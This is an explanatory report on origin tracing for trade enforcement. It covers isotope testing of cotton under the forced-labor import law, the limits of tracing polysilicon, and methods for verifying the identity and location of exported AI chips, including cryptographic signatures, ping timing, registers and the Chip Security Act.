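Here *R* is the number of heavy atoms divided by the number of light ones. The standard ratio for carbon is about 0.0112. A fiber with a ratio of 0.0109 has a carbon value (δ¹³C) of about −27‰, so it contains slightly less carbon-13 than the standard. For oxygen and hydrogen, the standard is based on ocean water.

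Eckmann and Beussman measured eight everyday cotton items, including undershirts, towels and gauze pads, 12 times each. A sample of 0.05 milligrams, about a millimeter of a single thread, was enough. Every pair of items differed in at least one of the three ratios, while three undershirts from the same package were indistinguishable.

Their figures can show how a classification works. Suppose an investigator finds a loose thread with a carbon value of −26.2‰ and an oxygen value of 29.5‰. One undershirt averaged −26.2‰ for carbon and 30.3‰ for oxygen, and one gauze pad averaged −26.3‰ and 26‰. The carbon averages are too close to tell the two items apart, but the oxygen averages differ. The thread's oxygen value is 1.1 standard deviations from the undershirt's average (standard deviation 0.7) and 3.5 from the gauze pad's (standard deviation 1).

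Squaring these distances and adding them to the squared distances for carbon gives a score of 1.3 for the undershirt and 12.5 for the gauze pad. If the two measurements are independent and normally distributed, a thread that came from an item would score above 6 only about one time in 20. With 6 as the cutoff, the investigator would keep the undershirt as a possible source and reject the gauze pad. Without a cutoff, the method would assign every thread to the nearest item, even if the true source was not among those compared.

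An origin test compares the sample with regions instead of items. This is harder because fields within a region differ in water, soil and weather, so the region's values vary and overlap with those of other regions. *Strontium isotope evidence for a trade network between southeastern Arabia and India* examined ancient cotton from Mleiha, in the United Arab Emirates. Wood from the surrounding area had strontium ratios between 0.7084 and 0.7092. The ancient cotton seeds and textiles had higher ratios than a modern plant from the site, which suggests that the cotton grew elsewhere.

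A value outside a region's range is good evidence that the cotton did not grow there, but one inside the range is weaker evidence that it did, since other places may share the range. Laboratories therefore usually report that a sample is "consistent with" a region.

### DNA tests and added markers

Cotton fibers also contain DNA, which comes from the seed and so identifies the species or variety but reveals little about where the plant grew. According to *Fungal foe*, a review of research on a cotton disease, a single species, upland cotton, makes up 95% of world production, and farmers grow cotton in more than 80 countries. A DNA test can still expose some false labels, for example if a shirt sold as long-staple Egyptian cotton contains only upland fiber.

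Companies can also add a marker, such as a short sequence of artificial DNA, when they gin or spin the cotton. A laboratory can look for the marker in the finished cloth.

| Method | What a laboratory can learn | What it cannot learn |
|---|---|---|
| Isotopes and trace elements | Whether the fiber resembles cotton from a region | Which factory spun or sewed it |
| Natural DNA | The species, and perhaps the variety | Where the plant grew |
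| Added marker | Whether some of the cotton passed the point where a company applied the marker | Where any unmarked cotton came from |

An isotopic test checks only part of what an importer has to show, because the UFLPA also covers goods processed in Xinjiang or made by listed companies. A shirt made from Brazilian cotton that a listed company spun into yarn would pass the test and still fall under the Act. These methods also provide no evidence about labor conditions, so a test can help in an applicability review but hardly at all in an exception review.

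### Xinjiang cotton in the shops

Bloomberg News twice had a laboratory test clothes that the Chinese online retailer Shein shipped to the United States. Prasso (2022), in *Shein's Cotton Tied to Chinese Region Accused of Forced Labor*, reported that garments in both rounds contained Xinjiang cotton.

CBP's results became public through a records request. Reuters' *US Customs finds garments made with banned Chinese cotton* (2023) reported on 86 tests of clothing and footwear that CBP collected in December 2022, April 2023 and May 2023. Thirteen (15%) were "consistent" with Xinjiang. The share was 27% in May (10 of 37) and 6% in the two earlier batches combined (3 of 49). CBP did not explain how it chose the garments, so the rise could reflect better targeting as easily as more Xinjiang cotton.

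The largest published study came from Applied DNA Sciences and Stratum Reservoir, two companies that sell testing. Ecotextile News reported that they tested 822 samples between February 2023 and March 2024 and found Xinjiang cotton in 19% of them. The sample included retailers outside the United States, according to Reuters' *Banned Chinese cotton found in 19% of US and global retailers' merchandise* (2024), so the figure is not a rate for American shops alone.

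According to Just Style, a clothing industry publication, 57% of the positive samples were labeled as American cotton and 12% as Brazilian. About a third contained only Xinjiang cotton, and the rest were blends. Fashion Dive reports that 42% of the blends contained Brazilian cotton. That is about 43 blends, but only about 19 positive samples were labeled as Brazilian. If the tests were right, many labels seem to have omitted Brazilian cotton as well as Xinjiang cotton.

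None of these tests seems to have a published error rate. That matters because most samples are probably clean, so even a small false positive rate has a large effect, as it did in the screen for diverted chips. If *p* is the true share of samples with Xinjiang cotton, *s* the share of those that the test catches, and *f* the share of clean samples it wrongly flags, the test will flag *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*) of all samples. The table solves for *p* using the 19% result and assuming that *s* is 90%.

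| Assumed false positive rate | True share with Xinjiang cotton | Share of positives that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21% | 100% |
| 5% | 16% | 78% |
| 10% | 11% | 53% |
| 15% | 5% | 25% |

CBP's two early batches give a rough upper limit on its laboratory's false positive rate. If all three positives were wrong, the observed rate would be about 6%, and allowing for chance, the true rate could be as high as about 17%. Applied DNA Sciences and Stratum Reservoir may have had a higher or lower rate. If theirs was 6%, about 15% of their samples would really have contained Xinjiang cotton, so the finding that a good deal of it was still reaching shops would probably hold. A positive result for any one shirt would be much less reliable.

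### How CBP uses the tests

Until recently, CBP sent samples to outside laboratories for testing. Reuters found that CBP had paid Oritain, a New Zealand testing company, more than $1.3 million for cotton analysis between 2020 and 2023. Eric Choy, a senior CBP official, said at the time that testing was not yet a "routine process", although a port could request it when someone made an allegation about a shipment. Jennifer Wexton, a member of Congress from Virginia, complained to DHS that CBP used the tests too little and that they cost too much, according to the Augusta Free Press.

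CBP has since expanded testing at laboratories in Savannah, Los Angeles and New York. In November 2024 it published a guide for importers. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg report that CBP acknowledged in the guide that it still could not test all imports, and warned that relying entirely on isotopic testing was neither feasible nor effective. The June 2026 guidance has an appendix on isotopic testing. McAllister and colleagues write that CBP may use the tests to assess claims about origin and the risk of "commingling", the mixing of material from different sources.

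An importer can submit a private laboratory's report along with its supply chain records. According to Eurofins' *US Authorities publish isotopic testing guidance*, the 2024 guide says the report should include a description and photographs of the product, the claimed origin, the method and the results. GHY's *Isotopic Testing* (2024) adds that reports should give statistical confidence levels and that the laboratory should document who handled each sample. CBP prescribes no standard method. One report can cover several shipments if the importer links it to each one with evidence such as style numbers or purchase orders.

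A clean test report proves little without those links. Choy told Reuters that a test on yarn "doesn't necessarily represent the actual shipment", because the spinner may have sold that yarn to someone else. Officials said that a test alone would not clear a detained shipment. In practice, a clean result supports the origin shown in the records but cannot replace a missing invoice.

CBP can also use a test against an importer. In *3 Key Insights from CBP's New Isotopic Testing Guidance for UFLPA Compliance*, Hinojosa (2024) writes that CBP may send a form asking for a product sample if the documents are not enough to release a shipment. Hinojosa works for Oritain, which benefits when importers worry about such tests. A match with Xinjiang would presumably give CBP at least enough suspicion to detain the goods over a potential Xinjiang input, and the importer would then have to explain the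 match. It is less clear whether CBP would treat one match as establishing the link to Xinjiang, which would let it exclude the goods outright.

A positive test result can reasonably carry more weight than a negative one, because the Act bars goods that contain even a single Xinjiang input. One sound positive result can therefore be enough to bar the goods, while a negative result covers only the fiber that the laboratory tested.

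GenuTrace, another company that offers origin testing, reports that CBP wants importers to test goods before they receive a detention notice. Results may not arrive within the 30 days allowed for answering one.

### Mixed goods

A laboratory that grinds up a blend measures its average. Suppose cotton from region A has an oxygen value of 30‰, cotton from region B has 26‰, and both have a standard deviation of 1‰. A blend with 20% from B averages 29.2‰, less than one standard deviation below pure A. The laboratory would probably report it as consistent with A, even if region B were Xinjiang. A blend can also have the same average as a region that supplied none of it. Equal parts of cotton from B and from a region with a value of 34‰ average 30‰, the same as A. Measuring more elements makes such coincidences rarer but does not rule them out.

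A garment can also combine cotton from several sources without blending them. In one undershirt that Eckmann and Beussman tested, the back panel had a different carbon value from the sleeves, perhaps because the factory cut them from different bolts. The sewing thread in another shirt differed far more from the cloth, with an oxygen value of 11.3‰ against 30.3‰, which may reflect synthetic fiber in the thread. Testing the cloth does not show where cotton in the thread came from, and polyester in a sample distorts the result unless the laboratory separates the fibers. One of CBP's positive results came from a Mickey T-shirt made of cotton and polyester.

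Sampling can also miss Xinjiang cotton. If 5% of the shirts in a shipment contain it and the importer tests ten at random, the importer will miss all of them about 60% of the time. Finding at least one with 95% probability would require testing 59 shirts.

### Reference libraries and similar climates

The reliability of a comparison depends on its reference samples. In its 2024 guide, CBP asks for a library of samples with known provenance from all commercially relevant growing regions. Oritain advertises hundreds of thousands of samples collected directly from farms. Collecting in Xinjiang became harder for some laboratories in August 2026, when China barred organizations and people in the country from dealing with Applied DNA Sciences and Stratum Reservoir, according to Xinhua's *China announces countermeasures against six U.S. entities* (2026). A laboratory can buy Chinese cotton abroad,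 but then it has to trust the seller's papers about where the cotton grew.

Old reference samples can also mislead, because a region's signature changes with its water and weather. In 2026, Xinjiang had its hottest summer since 1961, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), and managers of a demonstration field there switched to small, frequent irrigation. Either change could shift the ratios in that year's fiber, so samples from cooler years might match the 2026 crop poorly.

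False matches are most likely between places with similar climates, because isotope ratios depend on rain, heat and rock, while the UFLPA applies to an administrative region. The cotton districts of neighboring Central Asian countries are dry and depend on rivers fed by mountain snow, much like Xinjiang's. Strontium and other soil elements may distinguish them where oxygen and hydrogen cannot. Confusing Xinjiang with the rest of China matters far less, because Xinjiang accounts for 95.9% of the 2026 Chinese crop, according to Xinhua, so cotton that a test could identify only as Chinese would nearly always be from Xinjiang.

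### Polysilicon

Solar panels made up most of the value that CBP has stopped under the Act, but laboratories have much less evidence for tracing their origin. Manufacturers make solar cells from polysilicon, a very pure form of silicon. To produce it, refiners turn crude silicon into a gas, distill the gas and deposit silicon from it again. This removes impurities that might have identified the source quartz. Cell makers may then melt silicon from several refineries in one crucible.

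There seems to be no published test that can show whether a finished solar cell contains Xinjiang silicon. Even a test that identified the source of the quartz would not identify the refinery, and a panel could fall under the Act if either is in Xinjiang. CBP therefore depends on records, and Foley & Lardner say importers may have to trace solar products back to the quartzite or polysilicon.

### What a usable signature needs

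An origin test needs a physical signature that forms at the place of origin, survives processing, and costs more to swap than a cheat would gain. Cotton's isotope ratios are set where it grows and mostly survive processing, although bleaching and dyeing may shift the values. Impurities in quartz do not survive processing. An added marker meets the first two requirements if a company applies it to cotton at the gin, but someone has to guard the supply of markers, and a mill can still add unmarked fiber later. A chip's physical features might identify the chip, but they form at the factory and would not show where it went afterwards.

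A smuggler could change the isotopes in a bale only by growing the cotton again with different water, so it is much cheaper to send the laboratory a clean sample from a different bale. Suppose CBP thinks there is a 40% chance that a shipment contains Xinjiang cotton, and a test catches 90% of such cotton and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. If the laboratory takes its own sample, a clean result lowers the chance to about 7%. If suppliers with something to hide substitute a clean sample 30% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 20%. With the same rate of substitution, a test that never missed Xinjiang cotton would still leave a 17% chance, so an importer gains more from having an independent person take the sample than from a better instrument.

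## Identifying an AI chip and checking where it is

A chip's physical features form at the factory, so they can't show whether it was later diverted. A working chip, unlike a shirt, can respond to a message, and its response is another source of evidence.

An investigator tracing an AI chip may want to know who made its die, which unit it is, or where it is now. Each question needs its own method, and answering one reveals little about the others. For example, a laboratory can confirm that an H100 is genuine without learning whether its owner obtained it lawfully.

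### Who made the die

To find out which foundry made a die, a laboratory takes the chip apart. Technicians remove the lid, dissolve the packaging material with acid and photograph the bare silicon. Designers often leave a part number, logo or year in the top layers, but they can omit these to hide the chip's origin. So the technicians also cut through the die and examine the edge under an electron microscope. They measure the spacing of the transistors and the thickness of the metal layers above them, then compare the results with chips from known factories. Each foundry develops its own process, so transistors from different foundries differ even when the node name is the same.

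TechInsights has shown that this works in practice. In September 2023 it attributed the processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone to SMIC, China's largest foundry. About a year later it found a TSMC die in Huawei's Ascend processors, and that discovery exposed the Sophgo orders.

A chip's structure is stronger evidence of origin than the isotope test for cotton, because it forms at the foundry, survives packaging, and can't be imitated by a forger without a foundry. The weak point is again the sample. A teardown destroys the chip, so a laboratory can examine only a few, and Huawei may have used dies from more than one foundry in the same product. Someone also has to vouch for where the sample came from.

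A teardown does not identify the customer either, because the silicon looks the same whoever ordered it. The foundry's order records can show which company ordered the die.

The method is of little use with a smuggled Nvidia chip such as an H100, because nobody disputes that TSMC made the die. BIS needs to know which H100 it is, who bought it and where it went.

### Which unit it is

Server makers print serial numbers on a server's case and on the boards inside it. A customs officer can compare a label with an invoice without switching the machine on. But anyone with access to two servers can swap their labels, which prosecutors allege the defendants did in the Supermicro case. A serial number stored in the server's software is harder to alter, but software can still report a number that belongs to another machine.

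A cryptographic key inside the chip is much harder to copy. The manufacturer gives each chip a private key that never leaves the chip, and publishes or records a matching public key. To check the chip's identity, a server sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with its private key, and the server uses the public key to confirm that the right chip signed it.

As an example with small numbers, suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the server sends the number 4. The chip raises 4 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and returns the remainder, which is 16. The server raises 16 to the third power, giving 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, the number it sent, so the chip must have used the private key. Anyone could guess a private key this small, but real keys are too long to guess. The server picks a new random number each time, so a recording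 of an old reply would not pass a new check.

Nvidia has put such keys into its data center chips since the H100 generation, so that cloud customers can check that genuine hardware is processing their data. CAIS Action Fund, which lobbies for tighter controls, describes location checks in *The Chip Security Act* as an extension of security features that chips already have.

A key works only in a chip that is switched on and can exchange messages, so it cannot identify a server in a sealed crate at a port. A label can identify that server, but only if nobody has moved the label. An inspector in a data center can use both, and a mismatch between them is a warning sign.

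### Inspections and trackers

An in-person inspection is the most direct way to find out where a chip is. An inspector can count the machines, read their labels and have each chip sign a random number. The result is exact but holds only for the day of the visit, and the inspector needs the consent of the owner and usually of the host government.

The main drawback is scale. A team that could check 200 servers a day would need 50 working days to get through 10,000 servers, which hold 80,000 chips. A computer could message each of those chips once a day by sending slightly less than one message a second.

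US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in selected shipments that they considered likely to go to China, according to Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*. The people it quotes say that the authorities track only shipments already under investigation, and that the trackers can help build cases against those who profit from export violations. Each tracker stays with the box or the server, and the many shipments that nobody suspects have no tracker.

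Another method checks whether machines are still together. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes systems that regularly exchange messages with their neighbors. If one server is moved out of a data center, its neighbors detect that it is gone. The method does not reveal where the group is, so it would not detect a move of the whole group.

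Satellite positioning works poorly for AI chips. GPS signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data center, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out. They are also easy to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts the accuracy of satellite positioning at about 3 to 100 meters and that of methods based on nearby phone masts or wifi at about 50 to 500 meters. It advises against relying on either alone, because both have a long record of manipulation. Timing a chip's replies is far less precise, at roughly 10 to 1,000 km, but much harder to fake.

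### Timing a reply

In ping-based location verification, a server at a known place (a "landmark") sends a message to the chip and measures the time *t* until the signed reply arrives. The signal has to travel the distance *d* to the chip and the same distance back. Nothing travels faster than light, so 2*d* cannot exceed *c* × *t*, where *c* is the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond. Therefore:

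*d* ≤ *c* × *t* / 2

Each millisecond a server waits for a chip's reply adds 150 km to the chip's possible distance. If a server in Singapore gets a signed reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 km away. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. The chip was therefore not in Hong Kong when it replied, regardless of what its owner declared.

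Real replies take longer than the formula's minimum. Light travels about a third slower in glass fiber than in empty space, cables do not run in straight lines, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. Even over a perfectly straight fiber cable, a reply from Hong Kong would take about 26 milliseconds. These delays can only make the chip seem farther away than it is, so the limit stays valid but becomes less precise.

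The verifier could assume fiber speed and conclude that the chip in the example is within 500 km. That would be a better estimate but a weaker proof, because some links are faster than ordinary fiber. IAPS warns that using typical network speeds to convert delay into distance can give the wrong answer if an adversary has an unusually fast line. A limit based on the speed of light would still hold.

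A verifier can send the message many times and keep only the fastest reply. If the network in a lawful data center is so busy that only one reply in ten comes back within the limit, the chance that at least one of 50 replies arrives in time is about 99.5%. Repeated attempts don't help a chip in Hong Kong pass, because its replies can't travel faster than light.

The closer a data center is to China, the closer the landmark has to be. The table gives the straight-line distance from each of four cities to the nearest point in mainland China or Hainan, and the longest delay that would still rule out the chip being in either place.

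| Landmark | Nearest part of China | Reply must take less than |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | about 2,000 km | 13 milliseconds |
| Tokyo | about 1,100 km | 7 milliseconds |
| Seoul | about 400 km | 2.5 milliseconds |
| Taipei | about 180 km | 1.2 milliseconds |

A landmark in Singapore can therefore cover much of the region, including Malaysian data centers several hundred kilometers away. In Taiwan, a landmark would have to be fairly near each data center, because a signal crossing 120 km of fiber each way would use up the whole 1.2 milliseconds. A single server in Taipei could not cover the south of the island.

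Using several landmarks narrows the area, because the chip must be within the distance limit for each one. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best. At that accuracy, the method could not reliably distinguish a data center in Singapore from one across the strait in Johor, Malaysia.

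According to IAPS, locating an unknown chip with this method would take a dense network of landmarks and still raises unsolved problems. Confirming that a chip is outside China is much easier, and IAPS thinks this check is probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible. The researcher Erich Grunewald likewise told Transformer that officials "can rule out that the chip is further away".

Timing doesn't identify the chip, so the method depends on the chip's private key staying secret. If someone extracted the key, a machine in Singapore could answer for a chip in Shenzhen. IAPS thinks that technically advanced adversaries could defeat ping-based checks but that most smugglers would not try. That expectation may be optimistic for China, where the final buyers can include large companies with capable engineers and a lot to gain.

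### What a slow or missing reply shows

Neither a slow reply nor a missing one is conclusive by itself. A slow reply may mean that the chip is far away, but it may also come from a congested network or a badly placed landmark. A missing reply may mean that the chip was smuggled, but it could equally result from a broken chip, a power cut, a firewall, a spare server in storage, or a data center that its owner keeps off the internet for security.

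As a hypothetical example, suppose that BIS could check 10,000 exported chips, of which 500 (5%) have been diverted to China. Suppose also that 90% of the lawful chips reply in time and that smugglers fake a fast reply for 2% of the diverted ones.

| | Lawful chips | Diverted chips | Share diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast reply | 8,550 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Slow or no reply | 950 | 490 | 34% |

A fast reply cuts the chance of diversion from one in 20 to about one in 850, which could meet even the clear and convincing standard on where the chip was. A slow or missing reply raises the chance to about one in three. That is a good reason to investigate, but it falls short of the "more likely than not" standard that BIS must meet in a contested civil case. On these assumptions, a slow or missing reply would meet that standard only if fewer than about 5% of lawful chips failed to answer in time.

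The check is thus more useful for rebutting a presumption than for proving an accusation. A seller accused of letting a server go to China could produce a signed reply that the server sent from Johor the night before. BIS could not win a case by showing that the server had not replied, unless a rule already required it to reply.

A fast reply also leaves several of the legal questions open, because it indicates the chip's location only at that moment and does not reveal who owns or rents the chip. A server in Johor could answer within a millisecond every day while a company in Beijing uses all of the server's computing time over the internet. The November 2026 rule on data centers was meant to control this kind of remote use.

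### Costs, and who should run the checks

IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It would need new software on the chips and a network of landmark servers, but probably no new hardware. IAPS suggested that chip designers start with chips at high risk of diversion.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) is more cautious. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared methods by whether their results can be verified, how accurate they are, how well they resist cheating, and whether they can be repeated. They found pings and physical inspections the most feasible. Pings did better than other ways of locating a device, and better than inventory software, video inspections and mail-in inspections, in which the owner presumably sends in selected chips for checking. Pings also cost less than physical inspections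 and scale better. CSET therefore recommends a central ping system, with inspectors to follow up its leads, at a cost it calls "feasible but non-trivial".

The two cost judgments may be compatible, because IAPS priced the software system and CSET also has to account for follow-up. In the example above, 1,440 of 10,000 chips did not reply in time. If those chips are in 180 servers at 30 sites and each site visit costs $10,000, one round of visits would cost $300,000. If the system covered a million chips, inspections would soon cost far more than the software. The cheapest way to reduce the cost of inspections would be to help lawful data centers reply more reliably.

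CSET expects the system to generate leads and raise costs for smugglers, but it also says the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. This assessment is consistent with the calculation that one visit in three would find a diverted chip, compared with one in 20 if inspectors chose at random.

CSET proposes that a single body should know where every chip is supposed to be and check that it is there, however often the chip is sold. This could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. If each new owner had to report on the chip instead, responsibility could end up with a shell company that has no intention of reporting. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS operate the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Each responsible company would choose its own method at first, and BIS could make the best one mandatory after a test period.

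Nvidia has moved ahead of the regulators, announcing on November 30, 2026 that it will require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 chips and uses server data and message delays to judge whether chips are at their authorized locations. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) adds that the software is free and that Nvidia is setting up a team for national security and global intelligence. According to Voltgrid News, the announcement gave no start date.

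This puts some of the burden of proof on the customer by contract, without changing the law. It also creates the conflict of interest that CSET wants to avoid, since Nvidia earns money from the customers it would be checking. 100,000 chips is also far fewer than Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved in 2024 and 2025. The smuggled chips are presumably not running Nvidia's software, and their owners have good reason not to install it.

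### Registers of chip owners

A location check is more useful when the verifier knows where the chip should be. Every mobile phone has a unique number, and a network can refuse a phone whose number is on a list of stolen ones. IAPS describes a similar register for AI chips. Each entry would hold the chip's serial number or another identifier, the company that bought it, and the country or site where it is deployed. IAPS thinks such a register would make it impractical for most adversaries other than governments to fake locations on a large scale.

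No such register exists for exported chips, and BIS learns about many sales only if something goes wrong. A sale from Taiwan to an ordinary company in Japan may not need a license, in which case nobody has to tell BIS about it. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told AI Frontiers that "right now, there's no reliable way" for BIS to know where chips end up after export (*Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*).

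In June 2025, CNAS proposed that BIS use its existing powers to require notice of every export, reexport and change of ownership of a controlled AI chip. Unlike with a license requirement, the seller would not have to wait for permission. If a Taiwanese server maker sold a rack to a distributor in Singapore, who then sold it to an operator in Johor, BIS would receive two notices and know that the rack should be in Johor.

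If the operator then sold the rack secretly to a buyer in Shenzhen, BIS would receive no third notice, and its register would still show Johor, because a notification rule alone records only what people report. With pings as well, BIS would see that the chips were no longer responding from Johor and would know whom to ask. Using notifications and pings together also catches changes other than smuggling to China. For example, a rack registered in Japan that responds quickly from Malaysia is shown to be outside China, but it may have needed a license since November 19.

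The register would need careful upkeep. Operators replace failed chips and move servers between sites, and any unreported change would look like a possible diversion. The register would also show how much computing power each company has and where, which competitors and foreign intelligence services would like to know. Whoever holds the register would have to protect that information, which is another reason to decide early whether BIS, the designers or an independent body should hold it.

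### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill required chips under 3A090 and servers under 4A090 to have a "chip security mechanism" before export, and required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026.

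The committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), defines the mechanism broadly as software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure that makes it possible to reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. Pings would qualify, as would periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site. The Commerce Department would decide which to require. CAIS Action Fund says the audits are meant for data centers with no internet connection.

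The newer text of the bill would also require companies to tell BIS whenever the mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination, after a reasonable time to check or repair it. The original bill required exporters to report evidence of diversion. The change comes close to shifting the burden of production, and CAIS Action Fund describes the bill in those terms, saying that companies, "not the government", prove that chips are where they should be. But the clause requires only a report and does not treat an unconfirmed chip as diverted, so BIS would still have to prove a violation.

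The committee gave the Commerce Department more time than the original bill did. The last column of the table applies if the Act becomes law in December 2026 with the March deadlines.

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require a security mechanism on exported chips | 180 days | One year | December 2027 |
| Issue the rule on reporting failures | 180 days | One year | December 2027 |
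| Assess stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years | December 2028 |
| Require stronger mechanisms | Mandatory | Optional, within two years of the assessment | December 2030 |

Rehman, who stresses having no legal background, assumes that pressure from the chip industry lengthened the deadlines. Rehman's more substantial criticism is that the bill asks for "periodic" audits, which an owner may be able to predict and prepare for by rearranging the machines. Nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for this reason. Commerce could fix this when it writes the rules, because "periodic" does not forbid surprise visits. The bill also allows but does not require Commerce to keep a record of the location and end user of each exported chip. Without that record, the department would have no central list to compare with reports of failed checks.

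Nvidia has publicly objected that chips should have "no backdoors", "no kill switches" and "no spyware". CAIS Action Fund replies that, under its own terms, the bill may not be construed as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which disables a chip outside a permitted area. That answers the objection about kill switches. IAPS had listed disabling chips as one possible response to a failed location check, but the committee's version of the bill does not require it. The objection about backdoors is harder to dismiss entirely, because any function that answers outside messages gives attackers one more thing to study. But a ping that returns only a signature exposes very little. Transformer notes that it would not reveal the data on the chip or the chip's exact position.

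Other critics doubt that the plan is practical. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that it does not fit the way companies build, deploy and move chips. This objection would be serious if the bill required a single technology, but it allows several. Nvidia does not seem to consider tracking impractical. Newsroom America relays a November 2026 report by MIT Technology Review that the company privately told Representative Bill Foster, who backs the bill, that the bill's tracking requirements were technically doable. The Fleet Intelligence announcement a few weeks later also suggests this. The industry's remaining objection is mainly commercial, since foreign buyers may not want hardware that reports to an American company or agency.

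Supporters spent the second half of 2026 trying to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported the effort in July. It also covered the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, which deals with chipmaking equipment. On December 3, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

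According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Scott was the last lawmaker whose consent the supporters needed. He agreed shortly before a hearing at which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who supports all three bills, wants every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". A ping can usually show which country a chip is in, except near a border.

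Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act is now likely to become law. Negotiators had not released the final text by December 4, and it could still differ from the March version in its options, its deadlines and whether it requires Commerce to keep a register.

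## Transshipment of forced-labor goods and AI chips

A shirt made with Xinjiang cotton may pass through several countries, but to be sold in the United States it must enter through an American port, where CBP can hold it until the importer produces its records. A smuggled AI server moves in the opposite direction. It first goes from the factory to a country where the sale looks lawful, and is then illegally shipped onward from a warehouse where neither BIS nor the seller has staff.

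Whether goods are entering or leaving the country affects who is under pressure to produce evidence. An importer whose shirts are held at a port wants them back and pays for each day of delay. A server maker has usually been paid by the time a server disappears, and the buyer who knows where it went has nothing at risk in an American port. BIS can still fine the seller or cut off its exports, but it cannot detain a server that is already in Shenzhen.

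Third countries also matter differently under the two laws. Sewing a shirt in Vietnam can hide its Xinjiang cotton but does not make it legal to import. With chips, the first sale was often lawful. Until November 19, 2026, an ordinary company in Malaysia with no Chinese parent could buy an advanced chip without a license, so a smuggler had to hide only what would happen to the chip after that sale.

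### Xinjiang goods that arrive from elsewhere

Most of the value CBP has stopped under the UFLPA came from countries other than China. Malaysia has led by value, followed by Vietnam and Thailand, with China behind all three. China ranks higher by number of shipments because its stopped shipments are worth much less on average. At 2023 average values, 100 stopped shipments from Malaysia were worth about as much as 660 from China. The thousands of cheap drones CBP stopped in fiscal 2025 presumably raised China's share of the count.

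The United States has charged extra duties on Chinese solar cells since 2012. Chinese manufacturers responded by building plants in Malaysia, Vietnam, Thailand and Cambodia, which kept buying polysilicon and wafers from China. In 2021, researchers at Sheffield Hallam University estimated that Xinjiang made about 45% of the world's solar-grade polysilicon. Clothing follows a similar pattern. Factories in Vietnam and Bangladesh sew a great deal of cloth woven in China, and Xinjiang grows nearly all of China's cotton.

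A stopped shipment from Malaysia is therefore not by itself a sign that anyone tried to evade the Act. But some rerouting is deliberate. In August 2023 the Commerce Department concluded that several Chinese solar producers were doing only minor processing in Southeast Asia to avoid the duties. That inquiry was not about forced labor, but the panels took the same route as shipments stopped under the Act.

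For *Laundering Cotton* (Murphy et al., 2021), the Sheffield Hallam researchers also used customs records to trace yarn and cloth from five large Chinese producers that bought Xinjiang cotton. The goods went to more than 50 garment makers in countries including Indonesia, Sri Lanka and Bangladesh, and on to about 100 international brands. Because the records link companies rather than bales, they show which brands were exposed to Xinjiang cotton but don't prove that any one shirt contained it. A CBP officer who suspects a shirt from Indonesia has the same difficulty, which is why the Act leaves the importer to trace the cotton.

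### Separate supply lines and small parcels

A supplier can also comply with the Act by selling goods free of Xinjiang inputs to American customers and its other goods elsewhere. *Over-Exposed* (Crawford and Murphy, 2023) found that several large solar manufacturers had set up supply chains apparently free of Xinjiang inputs while still using Xinjiang material in other products. This is consistent with Bernreuter Research's description of separate production lines for the American market.

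The practice is lawful, but it can leave the amount of forced labor unchanged. Suppose a company makes 100 panels, 30 of them with Xinjiang polysilicon, and sells 25 in the United States. If all 25 come from the other 70, no American buyer gets a Xinjiang panel, but the company buys as much Xinjiang polysilicon as before. The Act has kept the goods out of the American market, which is all an import ban can do directly. An export control has a narrower aim, and it succeeds if a server goes to a lawful buyer in Japan instead of a Chinese one.

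Forced-labor goods could also enter in small parcels. Until 2025, the de minimis exemption let a person import up to $800 of goods a day without paying duty, and about 1.36 billion parcels entered this way in fiscal 2024. The UFLPA had always applied to them, but they arrived with much less information than ordinary cargo, so CBP had little to screen them with. CBP made 22,398 stops in fiscal 2025 by its new count. Even if all of them had been small parcels, that would be about one for every 60,000 that arrived the year before.

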